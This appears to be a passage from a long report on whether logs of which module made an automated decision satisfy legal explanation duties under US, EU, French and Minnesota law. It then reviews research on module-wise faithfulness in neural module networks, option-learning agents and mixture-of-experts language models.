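The CFPB has twice addressed lenders whose models are too complex to explain easily. *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (June 2022) states that lenders must give specific reasons for credit decisions based on complex algorithms, as they must for any others, and that an opaque model does not excuse them from this duty. The law firm Venable, in *CFPB Weighs in on Credit Denials by Lenders When Using AI* (2023), described this position as affirming duties that lenders already had.

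Regulation B includes sample forms that list common reasons for refusing credit. The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023) says that lenders, including those using AI, may not rely on this checklist if the listed reasons don't accurately and specifically identify their own. Another law firm's summary, Cooley's *CFPB Mandates Additional Specificity in Adverse Action Communications Based on AI* (2023), notes that the list is illustrative and doesn't cover every possible reason. A lender that knew only that "module B" had refused someone would therefore not meet the requirement by ticking "income insufficient".

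The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* page lists both circulars as withdrawn on 12 May 2025. They were among 67 documents the Bureau withdrew that day, during a review that had begun in April, according to the SBA Office of Advocacy's *CFPB Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions*. *Withdrawn! Sixty-Seven Pieces of Guidance Withdrawn by the CFPB*, an article from the trade association America's Credit Unions, quotes the Bureau's statement that the withdrawal "is not necessarily final". In the meantime, the Bureau decided that it should not enforce the documents or rely on them.

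The withdrawal affects enforcement more than the law itself. The circulars were policy statements about how to read an existing regulation, which remains in force. So does its official commentary, including the comment on combined systems, which was still on the CFPB's website in August 2026. Neither the regulation nor the commentary makes an exception for complex models. An applicant who receives a vague notice can still argue that it violates Regulation B, and consumer lawyers at NCLC (2025) have explained how to use the withdrawn documents in court. But she can no longer cite a current statement from the regulator that supports her position on algorithms.

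### A phone contract in Vienna

Article 15 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right of access to their personal data. Someone subject to a decision made solely by automated processing can also demand "meaningful information about the logic involved". The leading case on what this phrase means arose from a contract worth €10 a month.

An Austrian mobile phone company refused a contract to a customer, called CK in the court papers, because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found her insufficiently creditworthy. The data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to give CK meaningful information about the logic of the assessment. The firm went to court, arguing that trade secrecy protected everything it had not already told her, and lost in October 2019. The court noted that the firm had told CK it gave certain socio-demographic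 data "equal weighting", but had not explained enough for her to understand how it arrived at her score.

CK then tried to have the ruling enforced. The city of Vienna turned her down because it thought the firm had met its obligation, although the firm had given her no more information since the ruling. A second court, hearing her challenge to the city's decision, appointed an expert to work out what the firm had to tell her. The expert said the firm had to give her at least the data about her that went into each factor, the mathematical formula, the value she received for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted a list of scores produced by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that CK could check what the firm told her.

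It was worth checking because Dun & Bradstreet had shown CK a score indicating very good credit standing, but the refusal rested on an assessment that she could not pay €10 a month.

The Vienna court referred the matter to the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice of the European Union. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (27 February 2025), the judges held that CK was entitled to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data to produce the result. The explanation is meant to help people use their GDPR rights to express their view of an automated decision and to contest it, which they can't do effectively if they don't understand the reasons for it.

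The word "actually" mattered a good deal in this case. The Court held that Dun & Bradstreet had to explain how the real assessment had reached its result, and that the difference between this result and the one it had shown CK was also part of the logic involved. American and British courts similarly require officials to give their real reasons. A module report is useful evidence here. If a credit agency runs several scoring models, its log can show which one produced the score a phone company received. Explaining a different model, however clearly, would not meet the requirement.

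The log itself is not an explanation, though. The Court ruled out both "the mere communication of a complex mathematical formula, such as an algorithm" and a detailed description of every step in the process, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. Publishing all of module B's weights would therefore fail as the formula does, and a complete record of which components ran, in what order and for how long, would fail as the detailed description does. The complexity of the process does not excuse the firm from explaining it. The explanation must at least let the person understand which of her data the firm used, and the Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds that she must be able to understand how the firm used them.

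The expert's list included the formula, but for profiling of this kind the judges suggested something simpler. The Vienna court could find it sufficient for the firm to tell CK how far a change in her personal data would have led to a different result. This is a contrastive explanation. Someone who learns that two more years at the same address would have got her the contract knows which fact counted against her and roughly how much, without seeing the weights. But the judges offered this only as one acceptable answer, and they left the Vienna court to decide whether it would be clear enough.

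The variation has to be in the person's data. "Module A would have approved you" is also a counterfactual, but it changes the firm's software rather than CK's data. It might help a lawyer who suspects that the firm sent CK to the wrong module, but it doesn't show which of her data mattered.

To calculate what variation in the data would have changed the result, a firm with a router also has to let the router choose again each time the data change. Suppose an applicant earns €30,000 a year and is sent to module B, which would approve her only at €40,000. The router sends everyone who earns more than €35,000 to module A, which approves people from €38,000. An engineer who keeps B fixed and raises her income in small steps will report €40,000, but the true answer is €38,000, because module A would decide her application at that income.

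The judges did not reject Dun & Bradstreet's trade-secret claim outright, but a firm can't use such a claim to refuse all further explanation. It must give the supervisory authority or a court the information it wants to protect, and that body weighs the firm's interests against the person's and decides how much the person may see. The judges also held that EU law precluded an Austrian provision that generally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret. So a lender can't decide for itself that trade secrecy allows it to disclose only the name of a module.

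CK's claim was against the credit agency, even though the phone company had refused her. This follows from a December 2023 judgment about the German agency SCHUFA, in which the same court held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the company that receives it draws strongly on it. Applying that test requires identifying which component in effect settled the outcome, even when the components belong to different firms. Identifying that component determines who must explain the result but does not provide the explanation.

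### The right to explanation in the AI Act

The GDPR right applies only to decisions that software made alone. Article 86 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, also covers cases where a loan officer refuses someone because of a system's score. Under the text on the European Commission's *Article 86* page, the affected person is entitled to "clear and meaningful explanations" of what role the system played in the procedure that led to the decision, and of the decision's "main elements". The deployer, meaning the organisation that uses the system, must provide these explanations even if it bought the system from someone else.

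The right applies to most of the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act. Leaseurope, a leasing industry trade body, notes that these include assessing people's creditworthiness. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must believe it has harmed her health, safety or fundamental rights. Article 86 does not apply where another EU law already provides the same right, so someone in CK's position would still rely mainly on the GDPR.

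A module report comes closest to satisfying the part about the system's role. But that part concerns the system's role in the organisation's procedure, while a module report describes what happened inside the system. The applicant can't learn from it whether the software refused her application or advised a person who could overrule it. A bank might write: "Our risk module rated your application as high risk. A loan officer, who is free to disregard the rating, then read your file and refused the application." This explains the system's role quite well, partly by reporting which module acted.

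The bank would still owe her the main elements of the decision. The Act doesn't define "main elements", and "the rating was high" might count as one. The European consumer organisation BEUC (2026), which campaigned for the right, argues that the explanation must enable people to challenge the decision effectively. If so, the main elements have to include the considerations behind the rating, because an applicant can't dispute a rating without knowing what it was based on.

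It is hard to say whether anyone can use the right to an explanation yet, because Article 86 has formally applied since August 2026, but the rules that classify the systems it covers as high-risk don't apply until December 2027. In a consumer manual, Austria's social affairs ministry, the Sozialministerium (2025), gave 2 August 2026 as the date from which Article 86 would apply. In June 2026, the Council of the EU (2026) and the European Parliament adopted an amending regulation that postponed the main rules on Annex III systems, including the classification rules, to 2 December 2027. The regulation changed neither the wording of Article 86, which is in a different chapter, nor the date from which it applies. *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* by the Future of Privacy Forum confirms that the Act became generally applicable on the original date in August.

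A bank that refuses someone credit in December 2026 probably doesn't owe her an explanation under Article 86, because of the transitional rule in Article 111. If a high-risk system was already on the market or in service before the postponed rules take effect, the Act covers the companies that supply and use it only if its design changes significantly after that date. Every credit-scoring system in use this month belongs to that group. One could still argue that people can already use the right to an explanation because Annex III lists the systems, and the amending regulation doesn't expressly resolve the conflict. For systems intended for public authorities, suppliers and users have until 2 August 2030 to comply.

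### The French list

French law on public bodies is older and more detailed. An authority that bases an individual decision on an algorithm must mention this in the decision itself. That notice resembles a module report, since it truthfully tells the person that a certain kind of process was involved, and under French law it is only the first step. On request, article R. 311-3-1-2 of the Code of Relations between the Public and the Administration, which dates from a decree of March 2017, entitles the person to four kinds of information in an intelligible form (the wording here is a translation):

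1. "the degree and mode of contribution of the algorithmic processing" to the decision;
2. the data processed and their sources;
3. the parameters and, where applicable, their weights, as applied to the person's own situation;
4. the operations that the processing carried out.

Secrets protected by law are excepted.

Suppose a French city allocates nursery places with one module for new applicants and another for families who already have a child at the nursery. A parent who doesn't get a place asks for the four items. The module report gives her part of the first item, because it shows how the software contributed, but not how far officials could depart from its ranking. It also helps with the third. If one module gives distance from the nursery a weight of 0.5 and the other gives it 0.1, the city must know which module handled her case to tell her which weight it applied. The city must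 get the weight itself, the distance it recorded for her and the source of that figure from elsewhere.

The French list is compatible with the Court of Justice's view if the authority selects the weights that bear on the person's case and explains them in ordinary language, as the requirement of an intelligible form suggests. The list includes weights and operations, but the Court doesn't consider a formula or a description of every step an adequate explanation. A city that sent the parent a spreadsheet of 400 coefficients would probably meet neither standard.

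France also limits which systems an authority can use. In June 2018, the Constitutional Council, which reviews French legislation, held that the responsible authority must be able to explain to the person, in detail and intelligibly, how the processing worked in their case. An authority therefore may not base a decision solely on an algorithm that can revise its own rules without the authority's control and validation. This could exclude a router like the Pac-Man agent's contextual bandit if it kept learning while in service, because it would keep changing its rule for choosing between modules. It would still report correctly which module acted in every decision, but an authority that hadn't checked the new rule couldn't lawfully base a decision on the router alone.

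### Minnesota's right to question a result

Few American laws outside the credit field give people a right to reasons for automated decisions by private companies, but Minnesota's Consumer Data Privacy Act, in force since 31 July 2025, does. It applies when a company uses profiling for decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, such as those about housing or health care. Profiling means the automated processing of personal data to evaluate or predict things about someone. The consumer may question the result and learn "the reason that the profiling resulted in the decision". Where feasible, the company must also tell her "what actions the consumer might have taken to secure a different decision" and what she could do to secure one in future.

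She may also review the data the company used. If the decision rested on inaccurate data, she can have them corrected and have the company reconsider the decision. The Act exempts banks and much of the data financial firms hold, so it mostly adds to the American credit rules rather than repeating them.

The natural reading of the section is that a person must learn which facts about them mattered to the decision. Suppose a housing platform that uses software to choose between prospective tenants tried to comply by telling a rejected applicant that the reason was her assignment to the "strict" module. This would be a reason why the profiling led to the decision in the loosest philosophical sense, in which any information about causes explains. But it doesn't fit the rest of the section, because she can't act on the assignment without knowing what about her led to it, and she can't correct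 a module's name.

Minnesota's Act requires a counterfactual where feasible, whereas the Court of Justice only suggested one in its GDPR ruling. The Act also requires the counterfactual to describe an action the applicant could have taken. "If you were five years younger" describes a variation in personal data that might have changed the result, but it doesn't meet this requirement because nobody can make themselves younger. The platform would have to find a change within the applicant's power, such as providing a guarantor, and then rerun the whole system to confirm that it would have made a difference.

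### Module reports under each rule

The table sets out how far a module report goes under each of these rules, with their status in December 2026.

| Rule | Status | What a module report satisfies | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulation B, section 1002.9(b)(2) | In force, although the CFPB has withdrawn its circulars on algorithms | Nothing, unless the module's name states the factor, as "bankruptcy check" does | The specific, principal reasons for the refusal |
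| Regulation B, comment on combined systems | In force | It identifies the component that must supply the reasons | The factors that this component scored or reviewed |
| GDPR, Article 15, after *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* | In force | It helps to show which procedure the firm actually applied | Which personal data the firm used and how, in a concise and intelligible form |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Applicable on paper since August 2026, but probably of little use before December 2027 | Part of the system's role in the procedure | What people contributed to the decision, and its main elements |
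| French code, article R. 311-3-1-2 | In force since 2017 | Part of the mode of contribution, and which set of weights to look up | The degree of contribution, the data and their sources, the weights themselves, and the operations |
| Minnesota Consumer Data Privacy Act | In force since July 2025 | It identifies the tool that produced the result | The reason for the result and, where feasible, what the person could have done or could still do to change it |

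## Whether a designed module does the job its name suggests

A lender that writes "Refused by the bankruptcy check" states a factor, as Regulation B requires, only if the module checks for bankruptcies. If the module has instead learned to respond to a run of closed accounts, the log still correctly identifies which module acted, but the applicant gets a false reason. Apart from a number, all she learns from a module report comes from the module's name, so somebody has to check that the name matches what the module does.

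*Obtaining Faithful Interpretations from Compositional Neural Networks* (Subramanian, Bogin and colleagues, 2020) introduced a measure of module-wise faithfulness, the degree to which each module performs the operation given in its name or description. The measure compares a module's outputs with those a person would expect from its name. Module-wise faithfulness is narrower than the faithfulness of a whole explanation because it concerns one label at a time.

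### Programs made of named steps

They tested neural module networks, a design from 2016 for answering questions about pictures and later about text. A parser turns a sentence into a short program, and small learned modules carry out the steps. For the sentence "All the dogs are black", the program is:

`equal(count(find[dogs]), count(filter[black](find[dogs])))`

The network should find the dogs and count them, keep only the black ones and count those, and then check whether the two numbers match. The program looks like an explanation. It gives much more detail than "constraint policy" or "module B", since it lists every module that ran, in order, with the word each one received.

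In one of the paper's examples, the picture shows two dogs, only one of which is black. A basic network correctly answers "false", but its find module has taken over some of the filtering and fails to locate one of the dogs. Someone reading the program would wrongly believe that the network had located both dogs and then rejected one for its colour.

### Marking the modules' work

Subramanian and colleagues used two datasets. In NLVR2, the network is given two photographs and a sentence, and classifies the sentence as true or false of them. In DROP, it answers questions about a paragraph, often by counting, sorting or subtracting. Annotators marked the correct output of each module for 536 image examples and 215 text examples. The researchers supplied the correct programs when scoring the modules, so that the parser's mistakes would not lower the modules' scores.

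For images, a separate object detector proposes boxes around things in the photographs, and each module gives every box a probability. A module selects a box if the probability is above 0.5. The selection is correct if the box overlaps one that an annotator drew, with the shared area making up more than half of the total area the two boxes cover. Precision (P) is the share of selected boxes that are correct, and recall (R) is the share of annotated boxes that the module found. The faithfulness score combines them:

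F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

The researchers averaged this score over the examples. The detector sometimes proposes no suitable box, so even perfect modules could have reached only 0.89.

| Version of the network | Accuracy of final answers | Faithfulness (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| Flexible counter | 71.2% | 0.11 |
| Counter that only adds up probabilities | 68.4% | 0.28 |
| Restricted counter | 69.6% | 0.28 |
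| Restricted counter, words without context | 67.3% | 0.33 |
| Restricted counter, pretraining | 69.6% | 0.36 |
| Restricted counter, words without context, pretraining | 68.7% | 0.47 |

The most accurate of these networks was also the least faithful. A comparable network without modules got 71.7% of the answers right, and the flexible version was almost as accurate, but its modules mostly didn't do what their names suggested. The most faithful version was 2.5 points less accurate and got about halfway to the upper bound on faithfulness.

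The scores depend on the averaging method. If every use of a module counts separately, the flexible version scores 0.39 and the most faithful one 0.55. With a more lenient rule for near misses, the scores are 0.25 and 0.62. The most faithful version scores higher in both cases, but the gap is 0.16 in the first and 0.37 in the second.

The improvement was also uneven. The find module's score rose from 0.12 to 0.52, while the score for relocate, which should move from one object to a related one such as a dog's tongue, fell from 0.27 to 0.21 on the main measure. Rare objects scored badly even in programs where common ones scored well. Finding dogs scored 0.71 on average, and finding safety pins scored 0.05. A module's name can therefore be fairly accurate for ordinary cases but nearly worthless for unusual ones. This is a concern for anyone who would use such names in notices to applicants,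 because people with unusual circumstances are often the ones who need the explanation.

### How work moves to the wrong module

The underlying cause is that the basic networks learned only from final answers. Training adjusts all the modules together to reduce errors in the answer, and any division of labour that gives right answers scores equally well.

The flexible counter receives the visual features of the boxes as well as the probabilities from the earlier modules, so it can learn to recognise objects by itself. In one example it returned the correct number, three, although the find module had given meaningless probabilities to most of the boxes. Because the answer was right, training had little to correct in find.

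Subramanian and colleagues therefore tried a counter with no adjustable parameters, which just adds up the probabilities it receives. Its count can be right only if the earlier modules select roughly the right boxes. But it counts an object twice if two boxes overlap on it, and it counts twenty boxes with a probability of 5% each as one object. The restricted counter in the table is a compromise with fewer than 300 adjustable parameters. It uses them to discount overlapping and doubtful boxes, and it never receives the visual features.

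A module can also take over another module's job because it receives too much context. Suppose a photograph shows three cars, one of them red, and the program for the phrase "red car" is `filter[red](find[car])`. The find module should return all three cars, and filter should then keep the red one. Find receives only the word "car", but as a list of numbers that a language network has computed from the whole sentence, so the numbers can also encode that the car is red. Find may therefore learn to return only the red car, which filter then passes on unchanged.

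The final count is one in both cases, and nobody could detect the difference from the answer or the list of steps. Under the scoring rule, find has a precision of 1 and a recall of one third, so its F1 is 0.5. The module's behavior also varies with the sentence, since "blue car" would make it return blue cars. A reader who takes "find car" literally would conclude that the photograph contains one car.

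The remedy is to blank out the other words before computing the representation of "car". In another example, the find module selected no llamas in a picture that contained some, presumably because the sentence mentioned eating and the module was in effect searching for llamas that were eating. When the other words were blanked out, it selected the right boxes. *Neuro-Symbolic VQA* (Berlot-Attwell, 2021) describes the same problem with the phrase "red objects left of the cube". A module called "relate left" may also learn to pick out red things, which would make its name misleading.

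The pretraining in the table addresses the underlying cause more directly. Before the main task, the researchers trained the find and filter modules on simpler questions, such as whether a picture contains any red cars, for which they knew the correct boxes.

A badly chosen set of modules causes a similar problem. If the text network has no module for picking the largest number, then find has to select only the longest touchdown, although its name suggests that it selects all of them. The researchers measured the text modules by an error score, where lower is better. In the network whose module outputs they had supervised, removing the sorting and comparison modules raised the error from 6.5 to 8.4. Including a module that could answer any question directly also raised the error. Removing this module from a network that had to learn its programs without examples lowered the error from 9.5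 to 6.9, but also lowered the score for final answers from 63.5 to 60.8.

### Faithful modules and new questions

The evidence is mixed on whether modules that do what their names suggest, such as one that really finds cars, help the network answer questions it has never seen. On images, Subramanian and colleagues tested three versions of the network on programs longer than those in training, programs with more filter steps, and programs that combined two modules the network had never used together. The more faithful versions did no better, and the least faithful one tended to do best.

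On text, by contrast, supervising the modules' outputs raised a network's score from 32.3 to 78.3 when it was trained on questions about maximums and "greater than" and tested on minimums and "less than". In the main experiment, the same kind of supervision had lowered the text modules' error score from 11.2 to 6.5, with slightly better final answers.

A developer who cares only about accuracy may or may not end up with modules that do what their names suggest. Good performance, even on new kinds of question, isn't evidence that they do. To find out, someone has to examine each module's outputs.

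Checking a module's outputs requires knowing what the correct ones are. *Paired Examples as Indirect Supervision in Latent Decision Models* (2021) partly avoids this by training on pairs of questions that share a step and penalising the network when the shared step gives different outputs. A similar error score for the text modules fell from 46.3 to 13.0. *Multimodal Representations for Teacher-Guided Compositional Visual Reasoning* (2023) trains image modules on expected intermediate outputs, but acknowledges that some modules have none that a researcher could extract. A lender would face the same difficulty. It could compare the output of an income-estimating module with payslips, but a module called "risk" has no correct output for a single applicant and can only be judged on its record over many applicants.

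### Ready-made modules

By 2023, newer systems had dropped joint training. A language model writes the program, and the modules are existing networks already trained for a known purpose, such as detecting objects. This makes the names more trustworthy, but the division of labour can still be misleading. *Analyzing Modular Approaches for Visual Question Decomposition* (Khandelwal, Pavlick and Sun, 2023) examines one such system, ViperGPT, which includes a module, BLIP-2, that can answer questions about pictures on its own.

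With BLIP-2 as its only module, ViperGPT kept 95% of its average performance on questions with open answers and did better than the full system on multiple-choice questions. Without BLIP-2, it still kept 84% of its performance on open questions and 87% on multiple-choice ones, so the other modules could largely replace BLIP-2. A reader who sees a program that names five modules may therefore think the answer depended on a sequence of specialists, when one generalist would usually have been enough.

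A module can also do the job its name suggests, but do it badly. *Enhancing Visual Programming for Visual Reasoning via Probabilistic Graphs* (2025) examined 100 examples from each of three datasets in a similar system, VisProg, and traced most errors to the visual modules and very few to the programs. In one case, the question was whether a picture contained a laptop or chair made of plastic. The program correctly located both objects and queried the question-answering module about each. That module gave "no" a probability of 0.69 for a laptop that was plastic, so the final answer was wrong even though every step was accurately named.

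### Skills with numbers for names

Agents that learn skills by trial and error raise a harder problem, because nobody specifies what the skills are for. Many of these agents use the options framework. An option is a subpolicy with a set of situations in which it can start and a rule that gives its probability of stopping in each situation. *The Option-Critic Architecture* (Bacon, Harb and Precup, 2016) showed how an agent can learn its options from the task reward alone, with the designer choosing only how many to learn.

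A module report from such an agent would read "option 3", and an observer would have to name the option based on what it does. This seemed feasible at first. In a four-room maze, Bacon and colleagues found that options were more likely to stop near doorways, so "leave the room" might have been a reasonable label.

But option learning often degenerates in one of two ways, which *Discovering Temporal Structure* (2025) describes. Sometimes one option runs for the whole task, so the module report is the same at every step and carries no information. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning in Multi-Goal Spatial Navigation with Autonomous Mobile Robots* (2025) illustrates this with a robot's path coloured by option, which is a single colour throughout. In other cases the agent switches options at almost every step, and each option may shrink to a single action. If option 3 only ever moves the agent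 north, reporting "option 3" only tells the reader that the agent moved north.

Constant switching is a predictable result of the learning rule. The rule compares the value of continuing with option *o* in situation *s* with the value of choosing afresh:

A(s, o) = Q(s, o) − V(s)

When this advantage is negative, learning makes the option more likely to stop. Liu and Jing (2026), in *When Do Options Help?*, point out that if V(s) is the value of the best available option, the advantage can never be positive, because no option is better than the best one. In that case, learning can only make stopping more likely.

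The main remedy is a penalty for switching, called a deliberation cost, which *When Waiting is not an Option* (2017) subtracts from the reward. In effect, the agent drops an option only when the gain from switching exceeds the penalty. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, notes that the penalty can speed up learning but may lead to a worse policy. For agents that use one option throughout, it describes a method that learns where each option should be available. Designers still have to guess a suitable penalty, and *Discovering Temporal Structure* lists more general solutions as an open research problem. *Opportunity-Cost Option-Critic* (November 2026) replaces the fixed penalty with one the agent learns separately for each situation and option.

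These remedies affect how long an option runs and where, but they don't ensure that it has a job anyone could name. Liu and Jing examined what the options had learned in the four-room maze, using the original settings. The maze is small enough to work out which moves are good in every square, so they could check where each option had settled on a bad move. A typical option had done so in about 59% of squares.

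This figure was the same whether the agent had one option or eight. With eight, the chance that all the options were wrong in the same square fell from 59% to about 4%, and the expected number of steps to the goal fell from 959.5 to 220.5. The options were several poor attempts at the whole task that happened to fail in different places, not separate skills for different parts of it. With eight options, the router also chose a bad option in 42.7% of all squares when a good one was available.

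Having more options helped about as much when the agent was forced to choose a new one at every step, so the benefit did not come from skills that last several steps. The options were bad because their policies settled on the first move that looked promising and then stopped learning. When Liu and Jing added random moves to the second half of training, an agent with a single option needed 55.4 steps instead of 306.7, and it improved in all 350 runs. They regard deliberation costs as stopgaps because the pressure to end options remains.

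The result concerns options that an agent learns from one overall reward, so it doesn't apply directly to the Pac-Man agent, whose designers trained each policy separately on different rewards. But in option-critic-style agents, "option 5 acted" may mean only that the router selected one of several interchangeable options.

### When separate modules specialise

In *Is a Modular Architecture Enough?*, Mittal, Bengio and Lajoie (2022) built artificial tasks that, unlike the four-room maze, have an obvious correct way to be divided. Each task consists of several rules, and a signal shows which rule applies. Given the numbers 1 and 2, for example, the answer is 3 if the signal means "add" and 2 if it means "multiply". The researchers gave each modular network as many modules as there were rules, from 2 to 32, and trained about 20,000 models.

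They distinguished two faults. Collapse means that some modules go unused while others handle several rules. If R is the number of modules and p(m) the share of the work that module *m* does, one of their measures is:

Collapse = 1 − R × (the smallest p(m))

One measure shows how unevenly the modules share the work. With four modules, it is 0 if each does a quarter of the work and 1 if any module does nothing. A second measure detects poor specialisation, where several modules share the same rule, by comparing which module handles which rule with the nearest one-to-one assignment.

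A router that chooses modules at random shows no collapse, but its modules don't specialise. So a log in which every module appears equally often is no evidence that the modules have different jobs.

Networks with a fixed one-to-one assignment performed best in most of the comparisons, so specialisation was possible and useful, but ordinary training did not produce it. Modular networks that had to learn their own division of labour beat undivided networks only narrowly, and both faults got worse as the number of rules grew. Giving the router only the signal for the rule, without the distracting numbers, helped slightly.

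Béna and Goodman (2025), in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, made the division of labour even easier to find. Each of two small modules saw a picture of one digit, and the task required them to share only whether their digits were odd or even. The modules specialised only weakly even after the researchers removed about nine tenths of the possible connections between them. Specialisation was stronger when neurons and connections were very scarce, when each module had its own input, and when the two digits were unrelated. *On The Specialization of Neural Modules* (2024) reaches a similar conclusion from a mathematical model that generalises the red-car problem. In that model, a module fails to specialise if it receives any information from outside its intended part of the task.

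Many practical systems would fail these conditions. A lender might train an "income" module and a "fraud" module together, giving both plenty of capacity and the whole application form, whose entries are likely to be related. On this evidence, the lender should expect the two modules to overlap unless tests show otherwise.

*Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules* (2026) makes groups of neurons compete for inputs during training. The activity of the resulting groups tracks particular classes of input, with little loss of accuracy, but this correlation doesn't establish what each group does. *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (2026) uses a stricter test, which disables a supposed module and measures both the loss of its own function and the damage to other functions. If the lender's income module does what its name suggests,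 disabling it should spoil the income estimates and leave fraud detection intact.

### Testing a module before naming it

The researchers who built neural module networks named the modules first and hoped that each would learn to do the job its name described. Soligo, Ferraro and Boyle (2025), in *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules*, worked in the opposite order. They trained small networks to move through grids towards a goal or a key, sometimes while avoiding moving obstacles. During training they gave each neuron a position and penalised connections according to their strength and length, so that neurons that worked together ended up close to one another. An algorithm then divided the network into modules, which are groups of neurons with few connections between them. No router chooses between these modules, and all of them run at every step.

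To find out what a module did, the researchers disabled it by setting all its weights to −50 and recorded the agent's actions over 10,000 episodes. Disabling one module in a three-dimensional grid reduced forward and backward moves by 83%. In a flat grid, disabling another reduced up and down moves by 95%, which supports calling it an "up-and-down module". *Induced Modularity and Community Detection for Functionally Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, a project page on this work, shows an agent that can no longer move up or down but still heads for the goal and avoids obstacles by moving left and right.

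The labels were less accurate in a network with a weaker penalty on long connections. Disabling one module there cut up and down moves by 91%, but disabling the other cut left and right moves by only 42%. In the three-dimensional network, reversing the sign of every weight in a module reduced success by 73% on average, compared with 36% for disabling a module, because the agent moved the wrong way instead of not moving along that axis.

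Separating the modules reduced success by 11.4% and 12.5% in the two obstacle tasks, but by only 0.8% in the task with the keys, measured at the point where the modules emerged. The networks had only two hidden layers of 32 neurons, and Soligo and colleagues expect modules in more complex systems to be less independent.

A tested label of this kind identifies which moves a module controls, but not what it responds to. To find that out, the researchers had to look at the connections. When they trained a network in the same way to play the video game Pong, it formed a single module, so a module report would have been useless. But so few connections remained that they could see the network relied heavily on the position of the opponent's paddle, which had always followed the ball in training. An opponent that played differently would have misled the agent. When they retrained it without that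 input, it played almost as well.

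## Whether the active experts in a language model explain its output

Many large language models have a router that chooses modules far more often than the one in the Pac-Man agent. It makes a new choice for every fragment of text, in one layer after another, and software can log each choice. Engineers call the modules experts and the design a mixture of experts, but they usually don't assign the experts any subjects. Each expert has a number, and its job, if it has one, emerges during training. Researchers therefore have to work out a description of an expert before they can measure module-wise faithfulness against it. Several groups tried to work out such descriptions in 2026, and their conclusions conflict.

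### How a layer chooses its experts

A language model breaks text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It represents each token as a long list of numbers, called a hidden state, which comes to reflect the surrounding text as well. The hidden state passes through a stack of layers that each add to it, and the model predicts the next token from the final version. In an ordinary model, every layer contains one large network that processes every token. A mixture-of-experts layer instead has many smaller networks and runs only a few of them for each token, so the model can be much larger without more computation per token.

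Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026), in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, describe the usual procedure. Let *h* be a token's hidden state. The router is a table of weights, *P*, with one row for each expert, and multiplying the two gives every expert a score, or logit:

g = P h

The layer selects the *k* experts with the highest scores, a set we can call *S*, and turns their scores into weights. Models differ slightly in how they do this. In the version that *When Are Experts Misrouted?* (2026) describes, the weights of the selected experts add up to 1:

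wₑ = exp(gₑ) / Σ exp(gⱼ), where the sum runs over the experts *j* in *S*

Each selected expert then computes its own output, Eₑ(h), and the layer adds up the weighted outputs:

y = Σ wₑ Eₑ(h), where the sum runs over the experts *e* in *S*

Experts that aren't selected contribute nothing. If four selected experts have scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1, their weights are about 64%, 24%, 9% and 3%, but a report of which modules acted would list all four alike. Some models also have shared experts that process every token, so these would appear in every entry.

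### The full report for one answer

OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b has 24 layers with 32 experts each, and 4 experts per layer are active for each token. A report listing the active experts therefore needs 24 × 4 = 96 entries per token. A 500-token answer, perhaps 400 words, needs 48,000 entries, not counting the tokens of the question. An answer of the same length from Qwen3-30B-A3B, which has 48 layers and 8 active experts in each, would need 192,000.

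The report would also be much larger than the answer. There are 35,960 ways to choose 4 experts from 32, so recording one choice takes about 15 bits, and recording all 24 choices takes about 363 bits per token. For a 500-token answer, the report would fill about 23 kilobytes, while the answer fills about 2. Compression would shrink the report, because some combinations are more common than others, but nobody could read it as an explanation.

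A record of which experts were active contains a lot of information. Wang and colleagues cite security researchers who found that such records can leak what a user asked. But a record can be detailed enough to reconstruct the text without explaining it, just as a photocopy of a refusal letter doesn't explain the refusal.

A readable report would have to be far shorter, such as "expert 17 was active". Even this is ambiguous, because each layer has its own expert 17, so in gpt-oss-20b the label could refer to any of 24 separate networks.

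### Similar hidden states, similar experts

Wang and colleagues argue that what looks like specialisation is a by-product of how a model arranges its hidden states. The router only multiplies a hidden state by a fixed table, so two tokens with nearly the same hidden state must get nearly the same scores. In its simplest form, the limit for tokens *i* and *j* is:

‖P hᵢ − P hⱼ‖ ≤ ‖P‖ × ‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖

The left side is the distance between the two sets of scores. It can't exceed the distance between the hidden states times the constant ‖P‖, the largest factor by which the router can scale any difference. Wang and colleagues prove a tighter bound that focuses on the directions in which hidden states vary most, and they checked the pattern in five models.

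Tokens with similar hidden states get similar scores, but tokens with very different hidden states can too, and in the five models some did. The paper's abstract calls similarity of hidden states "both necessary and sufficient" to explain similar expert use, but the proof and the plots support only "sufficient". Two tokens that a log shows going to the same expert may therefore have little in common.

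Training can also make routing depend less on content. Developers often add a penalty for uneven use of the experts, since a router may otherwise send nearly everything to a few of them. Consider a batch of text in which every hidden state consists of a shared part and a part of its own. Wang and colleagues show that, under simplifying assumptions, the penalty is lowest when the shared part raises every expert's score by the same amount and so doesn't affect which experts are chosen. The router is thus trained to disregard whatever the tokens have in common. They found signs of this in gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI trained with such a penalty, but not in two models whose developers balanced expert use differently.

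The experts could still specialise in meaningful ways, since specialisation needs a router that sends similar tokens to the same experts. But three of the paper's experiments suggest that a reader would often guess wrong about what kind of similarity the hidden states capture.

One study compared which experts were activated in three mixture-of-experts models by solutions to 30 competition mathematics problems, written by 60 models. For each solution, the researchers listed the most-used experts, enough to account for 80% of the use. They measured the overlap between two lists by dividing the number of experts on both by the number on either. For example, two lists of eight with six experts in common overlap by 60%. Solutions to the same problem by different models overlapped by about 60%, no more than solutions to different problems by the same model, so changing the author altered expert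 use about as much as changing the problem did. Solutions to the same problem by the same model overlapped considerably more, so the routing was far from random, but it depended only partly on the mathematics.

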